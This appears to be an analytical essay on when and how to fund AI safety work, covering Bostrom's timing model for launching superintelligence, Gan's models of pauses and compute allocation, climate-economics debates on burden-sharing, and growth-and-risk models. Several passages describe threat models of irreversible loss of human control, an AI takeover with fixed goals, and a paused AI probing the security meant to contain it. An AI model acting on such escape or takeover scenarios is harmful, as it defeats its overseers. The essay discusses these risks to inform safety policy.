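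These experiments concern timing within a training run, so they don't show that research in 2026 is worth more than research in 2029. A developer who starts a run in 2030 can include safety data from the first day, using a method invented in 2029. The experiments do affect when a safety measure must be ready. If it works only in pretraining, researchers must have it ready before the run begins, and they can't wait to see what is wrong with the finished model. If it works in the last 1 percent of pretraining, they have almost the whole run to develop it.

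These measures also benefit only the model they are applied to, and developers replace their models often. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), pretraining every model for safety would be prohibitively expensive. The paper proposes using a small model with safety pretraining to teach others. Without some way to transfer the benefit, only the methods and data carry over to the next model, and developers have to pay again to apply them.

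### What later researchers have reused

One way to judge older research is to see whether later researchers still use it. Sam and colleagues took their safety data from Maini and colleagues. Tice and colleagues used one of O'Brien and colleagues' models as their baseline, which saved them most of a training run that would have taken about 20,000 hours of chip time. The Maini, Sam and Chen studies all used HarmBench, a 2024 collection of harmful requests, in their experiments. The automated researchers in the Chen study could make progress only because people had already built tests like HarmBench.

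Problems and tests seem to have lasted better than solutions. Wen and colleagues took the weak-to-strong problem from a 2023 paper, and it was still worth working on in 2026, but AI agents beat the older methods within days. O'Brien and colleagues found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo earlier protections against tampering. Old solutions can still contribute to new ones, however. One of the agents' best weak-to-strong methods, which scored 0.93, built on an existing technique for finding signs of truth inside a model.

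Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human researcher's idea as a starting point, and these agents did no better than those that chose their own direction. But both groups began by reading the published literature, so both were still building on years of earlier human research.

These examples are a biased sample because they leave out the research that nobody used again. Most of the reused work is also only a few years old, so it is little evidence of whether detailed safety research was worth paying for in 2014.

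The Global Priorities Project also published Ord's essay. In 2026, a curator of the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers whether the community had divided its efforts well since the essay appeared. One reader thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that other work had repeatedly drawn people and money away from the projects that made it grow. Another said their answer depended largely on giving less weight to short AI timelines than the people who dominate the discussion do.

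## Choosing when to slow development for safety work

Safety researchers need time as well as money, and a developer or government can give them more time by slowing AI development. During the delay, people go without whatever better AI would have provided, including cures, and some will die waiting for them. As with spending, the value of a delay depends on when it happens.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

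*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a "minimalist" model from 2021 by Damon Binder, which weighs two dangers against each other. Launching a superintelligent AI carries a one-off risk of extinction, P, which safety research lowers over time. Until the launch, humanity faces a background hazard, λ, from things like nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A superintelligence that worked as intended would remove this hazard.

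Someone who only wants humanity to survive both dangers should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing proportionally faster than the background hazard is eating away at the chance of getting that far. If research removes the launch risk at a steady yearly rate k, this means waiting while

$$P > \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+k}.$$

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, people should wait about 29 years and launch when the risk is just under 1 percent. If the hazard is 1 percent a year, they should launch after about eight years, at a risk of 9 percent.

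A government that fears for its own survival will use a higher hazard rate than one that thinks about all of humanity, so it will accept a riskier launch. A new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 15 percent to 8 percent could then make the world more dangerous, because a government that had been holding back might go ahead even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

### Counting the people who die while waiting

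Bostrom adds ordinary death, a much larger danger, to the risks of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

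The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, the average would be 1,400 years. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if

$$(1-P)\times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

so any risk below 97 percent would be acceptable. This depends on a cure for ageing. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

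Few people would launch at a risk of 97 percent if a few years of research could lower it, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Let $m_0$ be the yearly chance of death before the launch (1 in 40) and $m_1$ the chance afterwards (1 in 1,400). People alive today live longest on average if they wait while

$$P > \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}.$$

This is nearly the same rule as before, with the death rate in place of the extinction hazard. But the death rate is 2.5 percent a year, while the extinction hazard was 0.1 percent, so the best wait is much shorter. It falls from 29 years to eight months if the launch risk starts at 20 percent and drops by a tenth each year, and the risk at launch is then 18.6 percent.

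Waits are longest when research makes slow but useful progress. If the risk starts at 50 percent, people should launch immediately when research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, because waiting gains too little. They should wait 9.4 years if it removes 10 percent, 3.9 years if it removes 50 percent and 1.7 years if it removes 90 percent.

### A short pause once the system exists

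Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it as an assistant. He expects progress to slow again later as they run out of tractable problems.

In one scenario, the system is five years away and the launch risk is 50 percent today. Research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year until the system exists, then removes it at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent a year for five more years and 2 percent a year after that. The risk is about 39 percent when the system is ready, 27 percent after the first 3.6 months and 20 percent a year later. It is best to launch at that point, after a 1.3-year pause, because another year of research would lower the risk by only about one percentage point.

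Bostrom tries eight such scenarios. In most of them, the best pause for starting risks of 20 to 50 percent lasts between about four months and 1.3 years. If new medicine had already cut ordinary death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause in the five-year scenario would be 6.3 years, since fewer people would die while waiting.

The same scenario also gives people a reason to build the system quickly. If they could have it today, they should take it and then pause for 1.3 years, because the fastest safety research can happen only once the system exists. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

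The second half of this advice is more convincing than the first. The research speeds are guesses, and the model assumes that the burst of progress starts as soon as the system is ready, whatever people did before. A field that had skipped five years of training researchers, building tests and learning how to check an AI's work might get little use out of a 1.3-year pause.

Tests can improve on a fixed pause, because people can launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. Suppose nobody in the five-year scenario knows the starting risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99 percent. Periodic tests then lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent.

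### Why discounting can favour delay or haste

The 97 percent limit comes from giving a year of life in the 31st century the same weight as next year. With a pure time preference of 3 percent, a remaining life of 40 years counts as about 18 years, and one of 1,400 years as only 33. If the alternative is no launch, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch then drops from 97 to 44 percent.

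Discounting also affects how long to wait. With pure time preference ρ, and with each year of life after the launch Q times as good as a year now, people should wait while

$$P > \frac{(m_0+\rho)-(m_1+\rho)/Q}{m_0+\rho+k}.$$

The table applies this rule to a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
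|---|---|---|---|
| Longer but no better | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Longer and twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Longer and ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

If people gain only extra years, most of those years are centuries away and an impatient person hardly values them. Such a person mainly stands to lose the next few decades, so it makes sense to wait until the launch is safer. If life after the launch is also much better, waiting postpones an improvement that could have started immediately, and an impatient person minds that delay more. With research at this speed, discounting favours haste once life after the launch is more than about 23 percent better than life now.

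People may also value their thousandth extra year of life less than their tenth. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Allowing for this lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the discount rate is 3 percent and life after launch is twice as good. But even these more cautious people launch when the chance of killing everyone is 21 percent.

### Whether only living people count

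Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* illustrates the person-affecting view with a button that would create Eve, a woman who would have 60 happy years. On this view, nobody has a duty to press the button, because if nobody does, Eve never exists and can't complain. By the same reasoning, extinction does no wrong to the people who would never be born.

Philosophers dispute person-affecting views. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would enjoy good lives. If so, every person-affecting view is false, and the happiness of future generations may be a further reason to prevent extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom notes that Bostrom's focus on living people is uncharacteristic, since his earlier work stressed the quadrillions who might live in the far future.

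The best length for a pause depends largely on its aim. If the only aim is humanity's survival, Binder's rule applies. With the research speeds of the five-year scenario, the best pause is then about 66 years at a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and five and a half years at 1 percent a year. Both are much longer than the 1.3 years that is best for people alive today.

Those people would also want the launch at different times. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live ten more years would do best with a launch after four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 would want to wait almost 13 years.

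In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that living people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, which favours an earlier launch, and that a wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

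A third commenter defended the focus on living people as a fair description of how most people behave. Birth rates are falling, and nearly all political debate is about people alive now. But these facts show only that people care less about distant generations, and the calculation requires them not to care at all.

A footnote in the paper allows P to stand for the expected share of people who die at the launch, instead of the chance that everyone dies. A plan certain to kill 96 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would then pass the test. Almost everyone would reject that plan, so average life expectancy can't be all that matters to them. Bostrom presents the person-affecting view only as one component of a more plausible view. The calculation does show that delay has victims, whom models that count only extinction leave out.

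### What a month of delay buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a delay does most to prevent an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The paper assumes the same 18-month takeoff as Gan's paper on computing power. A pause removes the danger of each step to a stronger model, but the current model stays in use and remains dangerous.

Safety research during the pause lowers all the danger that comes later. The value of a month's pause is therefore

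$$\text{knowledge gained}\times\text{hazard still ahead}-\text{hazard of standing still}.$$

The hazard still ahead is the sum of all the monthly hazards to come. At the start it is 1.386, equivalent to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. (A total of H means a chance of $1-e^{-H}$.) Research with the usual 5 percent of computing power adds knowledge at a rate of 0.086 a month, which removes about 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Standing still has a hazard of only 0.002 a month, because the first model is fairly safe. A month's pause at the start thus saves

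$$0.086\times 1.386-0.002\approx 0.117.$$

The value falls as development proceeds and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the hazard of standing still is about 0.08 a month, roughly 35 times its starting level. About a third of the total danger has also passed, so there is less left for new knowledge to prevent.

With the usual amount of safety research, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the company also moves the computing power it used for capability research into safety, researchers learn roughly 2.2 times as fast and the chance falls to 15 percent.

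These numbers are less informative than they look because the main inputs are again judgments, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The group called itself highly uncertain and offered the 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent "for the sake of example." The 12-month cap on delays comes from its estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The 40 percent was its figure for a system of government risk limits, not for a pause. Gan assumed that this system would work like a year's pause at the start, then calculated how productive safety research must be to produce the 40 percent.

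So the fall from 75 to 40 percent is an assumption, and the fall to 15 percent depends on a further assumption about how much faster researchers learn with more computing power. The pattern over time depends less on the overall level of risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent and research were equally productive, a one-month pause at the start would save only 0.024, but pausing would still become harmful at month 15.9.

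### When a later pause is better

An early pause works well in this model partly because the model assumes that what researchers learn from the first system protects every later one. Some earlier protections against tampering lasted only a short time, which suggests that real safety knowledge can go out of date. Researchers may also learn more from stronger systems. Gan therefore varies how long safety knowledge lasts and how much more researchers learn from stronger systems, for a 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety.

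| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Risk after pausing at once | Risk after pausing at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Higher productivity alone doesn't justify waiting to pause. Capability rises slowly for most of the takeoff and then very fast, covering the upper half of its range in the last three months. At month 9.2, it has covered less than a fifth of the range, so research is only about 22 percent more productive than at the start. A company that waited for most of the threefold gain would have to pause in the dangerous final months.

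When knowledge also fades, the best time to start a pause moves to the middle of the takeoff, but pausing immediately is only about three percentage points worse. Fading knowledge raises risk far more than poor timing does, roughly doubling the risk that remains after the pause. In this scenario, pausing several months too early does little harm, but pausing a few months too late can be worse than not pausing.

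The AI Futures Project reaches a different conclusion from its own numbers. It thinks slowing down matters most late in the takeoff, when the risk of going too fast is greatest and smarter AI can help with alignment and government. It objects to fixed limits on research computing because they add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak.

Part of the disagreement is about what a company does while it slows down. Under the AI Futures Project's preferred system, outside assessors would judge each company's risk, and a company that caught its model misbehaving would have a strong reason to take it out of use. That would lower the hazard during a pause, and this hazard is what makes late pauses harmful in Gan's calculation.

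### Pauses that teach nothing

A pause in which researchers learn nothing still carries the risks of waiting, so it increases danger unless something else improves in the meantime.

A pause might reduce risk even if nobody learns anything during it, because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that resumes after a pause passes through the dangerous levels faster. A year's pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard during the wait but avoids 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. If the same pause starts at month 12.8 or later, it adds more hazard than it avoids, so it raises the risk unless it also produces safety progress.

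Slowing down without stopping raises the risk if safety research achieves nothing. Cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months and raises the risk by 5.4 points, because each dangerous model stays in use for longer. A rule that lets companies use only 21-month-old models for their research raises the risk by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end of the takeoff.

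The benefit of catching up quickly depends on the generous assumption that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. Bostrom warns that computing power and better algorithms could accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden, riskier jump when it ends. Society would also have had less practice living with weaker AI.

An early pause can do political damage too. If people decide it was pointless, they may refuse to pause later when it would help. Development might also move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. The AI Futures Project sees advantages in starting early, because a mild slowdown now would set a precedent and teach governments how to manage a stricter one. It recommends testing a rule that companies spend 5 to 20 percent of their computing power on safety, which would also make it more likely that people learn something from a later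 pause.

### Keeping the danger below a limit

Besides lowering total risk, a government might want to promise that it will cap the risk each company may create and delay no capability by more than 12 months. The AI Futures Project suggests such a cap, for example a 1 percent existential risk per month. Gan calculates when a government can keep both promises.

In the main scenario, the combined hazard from three companies can be at most 0.049 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI model would have a hazard about 57 times that high, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, or about 17 months in total. The whole takeoff can last at most 30 months, including a year's delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the halvings take more than 30 months, and no plan can meet both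 the hazard limit and the time limit.

Gan offers one plan that comes close to this theoretical limit. For the first year, companies use all their computing power for safety instead of serving customers or building stronger models. They then develop AI at the speed they would have without the pause. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, development at that speed takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest can go to safety.

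The plan keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, an 8 percent chance of catastrophe remains, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of their AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. If the government can be sure that research is as productive as assumed, another plan keeps both promises with seven and a half months of learning and a five-year loss of only 4.1 percent.

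But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. Measuring this would be worth funding before any pause, because better evidence could more than halve the cost or show that the two promises are incompatible.

A monthly limit can also change the best date for a pause. At the main limit, no single year-long pause is enough if companies return to their usual level of safety research afterwards. Suppose instead that the limit is 0.15 a month, research becomes three times as productive and half of early knowledge fades. A year-long pause then keeps the danger below the limit only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Knowledge from an earlier pause would be too weak by the end, and a later pause would start after the danger had already passed the limit.

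### Where the two models disagree

| | Bostrom | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The most good years of life for people now alive | The lowest chance of catastrophe |
| Danger while waiting | Ordinary deaths, 2.5% a year | The AI model already in use |
| Risk if nobody waits | Seven values from 1% to 99% | 75%, a judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Longest delay allowed | No limit | 12 months, because of a rival |
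| Best pause | Usually months to a few years, once a system is ready to launch | 12 months, as soon as AI can fully automate coding |

The recommended "late" and "early" dates are closer together than they sound, because Gan's takeoff starts when AI can do much of the research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give median dates for that point ranging from 2027 to 2030. Neither model is an argument for stopping all AI development today, and Gan's does not cover a pause before the takeoff begins.

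Bostrom and Gan differ more about whether a finished but unreleased system is dangerous. In Bostrom's main model, it does no harm until launch, so researchers can study it safely. In Gan's scenario, the final system at full speed has a hazard of about 0.6 a month even if development stops. Pausing then for 3.6 months, the length of Bostrom's most productive research phase, would by itself carry about a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

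That figure describes a system that stays in ordinary use. A developer could make a late pause much safer by taking the system out of use and studying it behind strong security. But that security has to work against an AI that may be better than its guards at finding weaknesses, and the developer would have to build and test the security before the pause began.

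## Deciding who pays: present or future people, customers or developers

When a developer pauses or builds stronger security, somebody has to give something up, and it may not be the people who benefit. Climate economists have argued for decades about this kind of burden-shifting, moving the cost of protection from one generation or group to another. Much of the debate is over whether people today should pay to protect descendants who will probably be richer.

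### Richer descendants

The economist Thomas Schelling thought rich countries should ask what else the money for cutting emissions could do. Schelling's encyclopedia article *Greenhouse Effect* puts the cost of worthwhile cuts at about 2 percent of national output every year, forever, which was then more than $100 billion a year for the United States. Much of the benefit would go to people in poor countries, who depend more on farming. But Schelling expected that if rich countries offered to spend $200 billion a year to benefit poor countries 50 years later, the poor countries would ask for the money immediately. They could use it for economic development, which was also their best defence against climate change.

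Schelling (2000), in *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, described emission cuts as a foreign aid programme that ought to compete with other foreign aid. On this view, the value of the benefits depends on how rich the recipients will be. Pure time preference is irrelevant, because people are impatient only about their own consumption. If incomes in a poor country quadruple before the benefits arrive, and θ is 1 in the Ramsey rule, emission cuts must save people there $4 to do as much good as giving their great-grandparents $1 today. Tol (2026), in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling*, writes that economists have largely ignored this argument.

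Few people who argue for delay because future people will be richer also propose more aid to today's poor. Project Syndicate's *Saved by Taxes* discusses the claim that people need $70 today more than the richer people of 2100 will need $500. When the article appeared, average income was about $40,000 in the richest countries and less than $6,000 in the poorer half of the world. If θ is 1, $500 is worth no more to someone with the higher income than $75 is to someone with the lower one. Anyone who wants to leave the bill to richer descendants should therefore also support much higher taxes on today's rich to benefit today's poor.

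### Protection without a sacrifice

Broome (2018) argues in *Efficiency and Future Generations* that the present generation might be able to protect its descendants without giving up anything. Greenhouse gas emissions are an externality, meaning that the people who cause them do not pay for the harm they do to others. This makes the economy inefficient, so correcting it creates a gain that people could share so that nobody loses. People today leave their descendants useful things, such as roads and factories, along with a damaged atmosphere. Their descendants would prefer fewer roads and less damage, which people today can give them by investing differently. Broome, a philosopher, credits the economist Duncan Foley with this view of climate policy.

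In an example with invented numbers, the present generation produces 100, consumes 80 and invests 20 in roads and factories, which will give the next generation 40. The next generation has another 100 of its own but suffers 30 in climate damage. Spending 10 on protection now would prevent all the damage.

| What the present generation does | Its own consumption | What the next generation has |
|---|---|---|
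| Nothing | 80 | 110 |
| Pays for protection by consuming less | 70 | 140 |
| Pays for protection by building fewer roads and factories | 80 | 120 |

In the last row, the present generation loses nothing and the next one gains 10, because each unit spent on protection saves 3 while a unit of ordinary investment yields only 2. If protection prevented only half the damage, the same switch would leave the next generation with 105, less than if nobody had acted.

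A government can make the switch by borrowing. It borrows 10 from savers who would otherwise have invested it in roads and factories, and spends it on protection. Future taxpayers repay 20, as much as the savers would have earned elsewhere, and avoid damage of 30. The present generation can also gain. If the government borrows 13 and gives 3 of it to people today, they consume 83 and the next generation still has 114.

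Broome explains that unborn people can, in effect, send real goods back in time through people whose lives overlap with both generations. A young person gives up some goods for an old person now, then receives goods in old age from someone younger. In *A World Climate Bank*, Broome and Foley (2016) proposed a new institution that would let governments use public debt to pay for emission cuts in this way.

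*Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win*, by Kotlikoff, Kubler, Jeffrey Sachs and colleagues, calculates the size of the transfers between generations. Without any transfers, a carbon tax lowers the welfare of current generations by up to 0.84 percent and raises that of future generations by up to 7.54 percent. If warming does six times as much damage, a carbon tax with transfers could make every generation almost 5 percent better off. But some future generations would have to pay taxes worth 50.1 percent of their lifetime consumption to compensate earlier ones, who would receive up to 10.3 percent. Waiting 20 years to start would halve the gains.

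A follow-up, *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?*, limits the burden on any generation in any region to 10 percent and still finds a gain of at least 4 percent for everyone. That result requires all major emitters to adopt the tax at once.

### Objections to sending the bill forward

The University of Nottingham's *Can our grandchildren help us fund the transition to net zero?* disputes two common objections to debt finance. One is that debt can't shift the burden to future people, because the steel and labour for protection must come from something that would have benefited people today. This is too strong because, as the example shows, the resources can come from investment that would have benefited people later. The objection is right if the borrowing leads people to consume less, or if there isn't enough ordinary investment to divert.

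The other objection is that it is immoral for people who cause a problem to make their victims pay for the solution. Broome agrees that emitters treat their victims unjustly and that a solution without sacrifice does not correct this. Most cost-benefit studies, including those of Stern and Nordhaus, also find that the present generation should make some sacrifice, although the economist Armon Rezai disagrees. But people have refused for decades to make this sacrifice, so Broome prefers a policy that appeals to their self-interest. Lawlor replies that the argument depends on several doubtful assumptions and could harm both present and future generations. If a government borrowed the money and wasted it, future people would have to repay the debt and still suffer the damage.

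Another difficulty is that most people in the distant future would not exist under a different climate policy, because a large change in the economy alters who meets whom and which children they have. We therefore can't say that the policy leaves each of them no worse off. Broome instead compares the resources available to future people, whoever they are, but he admits that this makes the result less important in practice. In *A World Climate Bank*, a response to the proposal, Arrhenius points out that a much larger population could have the same total resources as today's and still live in misery.

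### Borrowing against AI wealth

This philosophical difficulty hardly arises if the danger from AI is near, because most of the people who would benefit from a loan, and most of those who would repay it, are already alive. Borrowing would mainly move the cost to later in their lives.

That could still be attractive if AI makes them rich. In the earlier example of 10 percent growth for ten years with θ at 2, an extra dollar is worth about a seventh as much to people at the end as at the start. If a government borrows $100 at 2 percent after inflation, people repay $122, which reduces their wellbeing only as much as losing $17 would today. But the loan is this cheap only if lenders don't expect the boom. If they did, they would ask for the Ramsey rate of 21 percent, and people would repay about $817, which would reduce their wellbeing as much as losing $111 would today.

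Lenders also get their money back only if things go well. Rendall argues in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy* that even if people will be richer on average, this is no reason to discount harms in the futures where they are not. Nor is it a reason to ignore the futures in which a loan could not easily be repaid. A lender who sees a one-in-four chance that nobody will be left to repay must be promised $133 for every $100 lent, before any interest. Because extinction would make every other investment worthless too, this risk is a reason to save less overall rather than to avoid safety bonds in particular. An economic collapse that people survived would be a bigger problem for debt finance, because they would have to repay the debt when they were poorest.

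Borrowing also can't supply chips or experienced researchers from the future, so safety work done now has to use existing resources, whoever lends the money.

### Whether growth makes people safer

Growth could affect people's willingness to pay for safety as well as their ability to do so. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) formalizes this idea and argues that faster technological progress across the whole economy usually makes long-term survival more likely, even if new technologies are dangerous.

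If the hazard depends only on which technologies exist, a sudden ten-year leap in technology removes ten years of exposure and leaves the rest of the path unchanged. Stopping progress forever would make a catastrophe inevitable, because the hazard would never fall to zero. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard at first, but people would probably have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

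The rest concerns wealth. The hazard in the model is

$$h = \bar{h}\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},$$

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and $\bar{h}$ sets the overall level of danger. They give up the remaining 1 − x for safety, through research or by not using dangerous technologies. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, and giving up half of consumption cuts it by three-quarters. A society that doubled its technology and spent all the extra output on safety would therefore halve its hazard.

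In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people are poor at first and value extra consumption highly, so they give up nothing for safety and the hazard grows with technology. As they get richer, they pay more for survival, as in Hall and Jones's work on health, and eventually the hazard falls. This rise and fall is their "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after a similar pattern in pollution.

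In their example, growth is 2 percent, θ is 1.5 and the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe forever is about 65 percent. A ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

In this example, the best plan is to spend nothing on safety until the peak, but this case for deferral depends on the low starting hazard. According to the model's equations, people should start paying immediately if the hazard is above roughly 0.25 percent a year, which is far below the monthly figures in Gan's scenarios. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also call the long period without spending "potentially unappealing" and note that it disappears if the first safety measures are very effective.

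### When growth does not help

Long-term survival is possible in the model only if θ is above 1. If θ is 1 or less, people keep finding extra consumption too valuable to give up, and the hazard never falls fast enough to prevent an eventual catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that θ is above 1, but the value-of-life studies that Lashkari cites imply that it is 1 or less.

If dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve at their usual pace, catastrophe can become certain in a world that might otherwise have avoided it. The model therefore gives little support to speeding up AI alone.

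Much of the danger may come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, introducing it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If the hazard rises with the square of the pace, doubling the pace means half as much time at four times the hazard, which doubles the total risk. With a good policy response, faster progress can still lower the total, because it leads people to spend more on safety. But this relies partly on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, rather than equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

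The newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes this as a case for steering instead of slowing down. That goes further than the paper, because in the 2024 version wealth lowers risk largely by leading people to impose severe regulation on dangerous technologies sooner. Growth does little to lower risk in this way if governments never respond.

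In a discussion of the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that rivalry may lead countries to build dangerous technologies however rich they are, because they fear conquest. Growiec and Prettner add that the model assumes people are still in charge. If AI takes over with fixed goals before anyone has understood that growth is dangerous, it may never pay for the necessary protection.

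### Customers or capability research

An AI company can take computing power for safety from customers or from capability research. This choice resembles the one in the two-generation example, where people funded protection by consuming less or by investing less in something else. Gan's model of compute allocation compares the two sources by how much taking compute from each reduces the hazard per unit of customer services lost.

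Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time but leaves people exposed to the existing models for longer. On balance, taking a percentage point of computing power from capability research reduces the hazard 25 percent more than taking a point from customers does.

But customers then wait longer, both for better models and for the chips that capability research no longer needs once development is complete. How much they lose depends on how many of those chips can serve them. If all of them can, customers' share of computing power rises to 95 percent at the end, and taking a percentage point from capability research deprives them of 68 percent more services than taking it from them directly. The safety gain is only 25 percent larger, so the point should come from customers' share. If none of the chips can serve them, their share returns to 45 percent, and taking the point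 from capability research deprives them of 6 percent less. Some of the computing power should then come from capability research too.

The break-even point is a final customer share of 63.5 percent. Gan measures services by the square root of computing power, and customers have a 35.2 percent share during the takeoff once they have paid for the extra safety work. Finishing development therefore raises the value of their services by a proportion

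$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{final share}}{0.352}}-1.$$

The figure is 64 percent if all the freed chips can serve customers and 13 percent if none can. Capability research is the cheaper source when the figure is below about 34 percent, which happens if the final share is below 63.5 percent.

### Why the spending comes early

In the baseline scenario, customers lose 11.5 percent of services, the most that Gan allows. If the company takes a constant share of services from them, 14.8 percent of computing power goes to safety instead of 5 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it takes more at the start and less later, the risk falls to 51 percent for the same loss of services.

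A simple schedule achieves most of this by giving safety about 26 percent of computing power for the first 12 months and 5 percent for the last six, which lowers the risk to 52 percent. Knowledge gained early protects people for the rest of the takeoff. Customers also lose less when computing power is diverted early, because each percentage point provides fewer services when there is less computing power in total and the models running on it are weaker.

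In growth models such as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, people spend a larger share on safety as they get richer. Gan gets the opposite pattern partly by valuing a unit of customer services the same at every date, apart from a 3 percent discount rate, however many services people already have. The danger in the model also ends with the takeoff, so safety knowledge gained late protects little. And learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not on the amount, so a company gains nothing by waiting until it has more chips. Waiting could still make sense if safety research became more productive during the takeoff, but its productivity would have to rise more than 3.16-fold to reverse the pattern even briefly.

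### What changes the answer

The table shows how the break-even share changes when one assumption changes. Capability research is the cheaper source if customers' final share is below the break-even share.

| Assumption | Break-even customer share | Who should pay if all freed chips can serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Customers |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing power, not 50% | 97.4% | Capability research too |
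| Customers may lose 34.5% of services, not 11.5% | 106.5% | Capability research too |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, not half | 116.0% | Capability research too |
| Extra services lose value faster (fourth root, not square root) | 239.9% | Capability research too |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |

A figure above 100 percent means capability research is the cheaper source whatever happens to the freed chips. In the last row, customers should pay even if none of those chips can serve them. The break-even share doesn't depend on the overall chance of catastrophe, and it barely depends on the length of the takeoff.

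The evidence on real companies favours slowing capability research over rationing customers more than the baseline does. Slowing research becomes the better choice once it uses more than about 64 percent of computing power. Gan calculates from Anthropic's financial filing that at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to paying customers. The remaining share, at least 73 percent, covers free users and internal use as well as research, so research could still account for less than 64 percent. Short-run estimates of demand for AI services also suggest that the value of extra services falls much faster than the square root implies, which further favours slowing research.

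At the baseline budget, the source matters less than the timing. Even if none of the freed chips can serve customers, a plan that also cuts capability research improves on the best customer-funded plan by less than one percentage point. With a budget six times as large, the gain is about 16 percentage points.

A regulator could impose such a plan without knowing how productive safety research is. When Gan varies this and similar unknowns, a fixed split chosen in advance leaves the risk within 0.15 points of the best split among the same options. The gap is much larger, up to 5.9 points, if safety research also makes models stronger. Slowing capability research then sets the company back less than the regulator expected, so the company could have done more safety research.

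Companies have not agreed on any such split. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan notes that the accord doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety or specify who should give it up.

### Taxes and liability

Gan's model has no prices, so it can show which services or research to cut but not who pays for the safety work. One option is a tax. The Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) calls extinction "the last externality", and the standard remedy for an externality is to charge the people who cause it. Broome explains that this improves efficiency even if the victims never receive the money. A government could therefore spend the revenue on safety research, and Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips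 should fund it.

A flat tax on chips would fall on safety research as well as on capability research and customers. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, so a government could tax training at a higher rate. Separating safety research from capability research is harder, because some research advances both. Gan also cites a finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes are inadequate when developers hold different beliefs about the risk.

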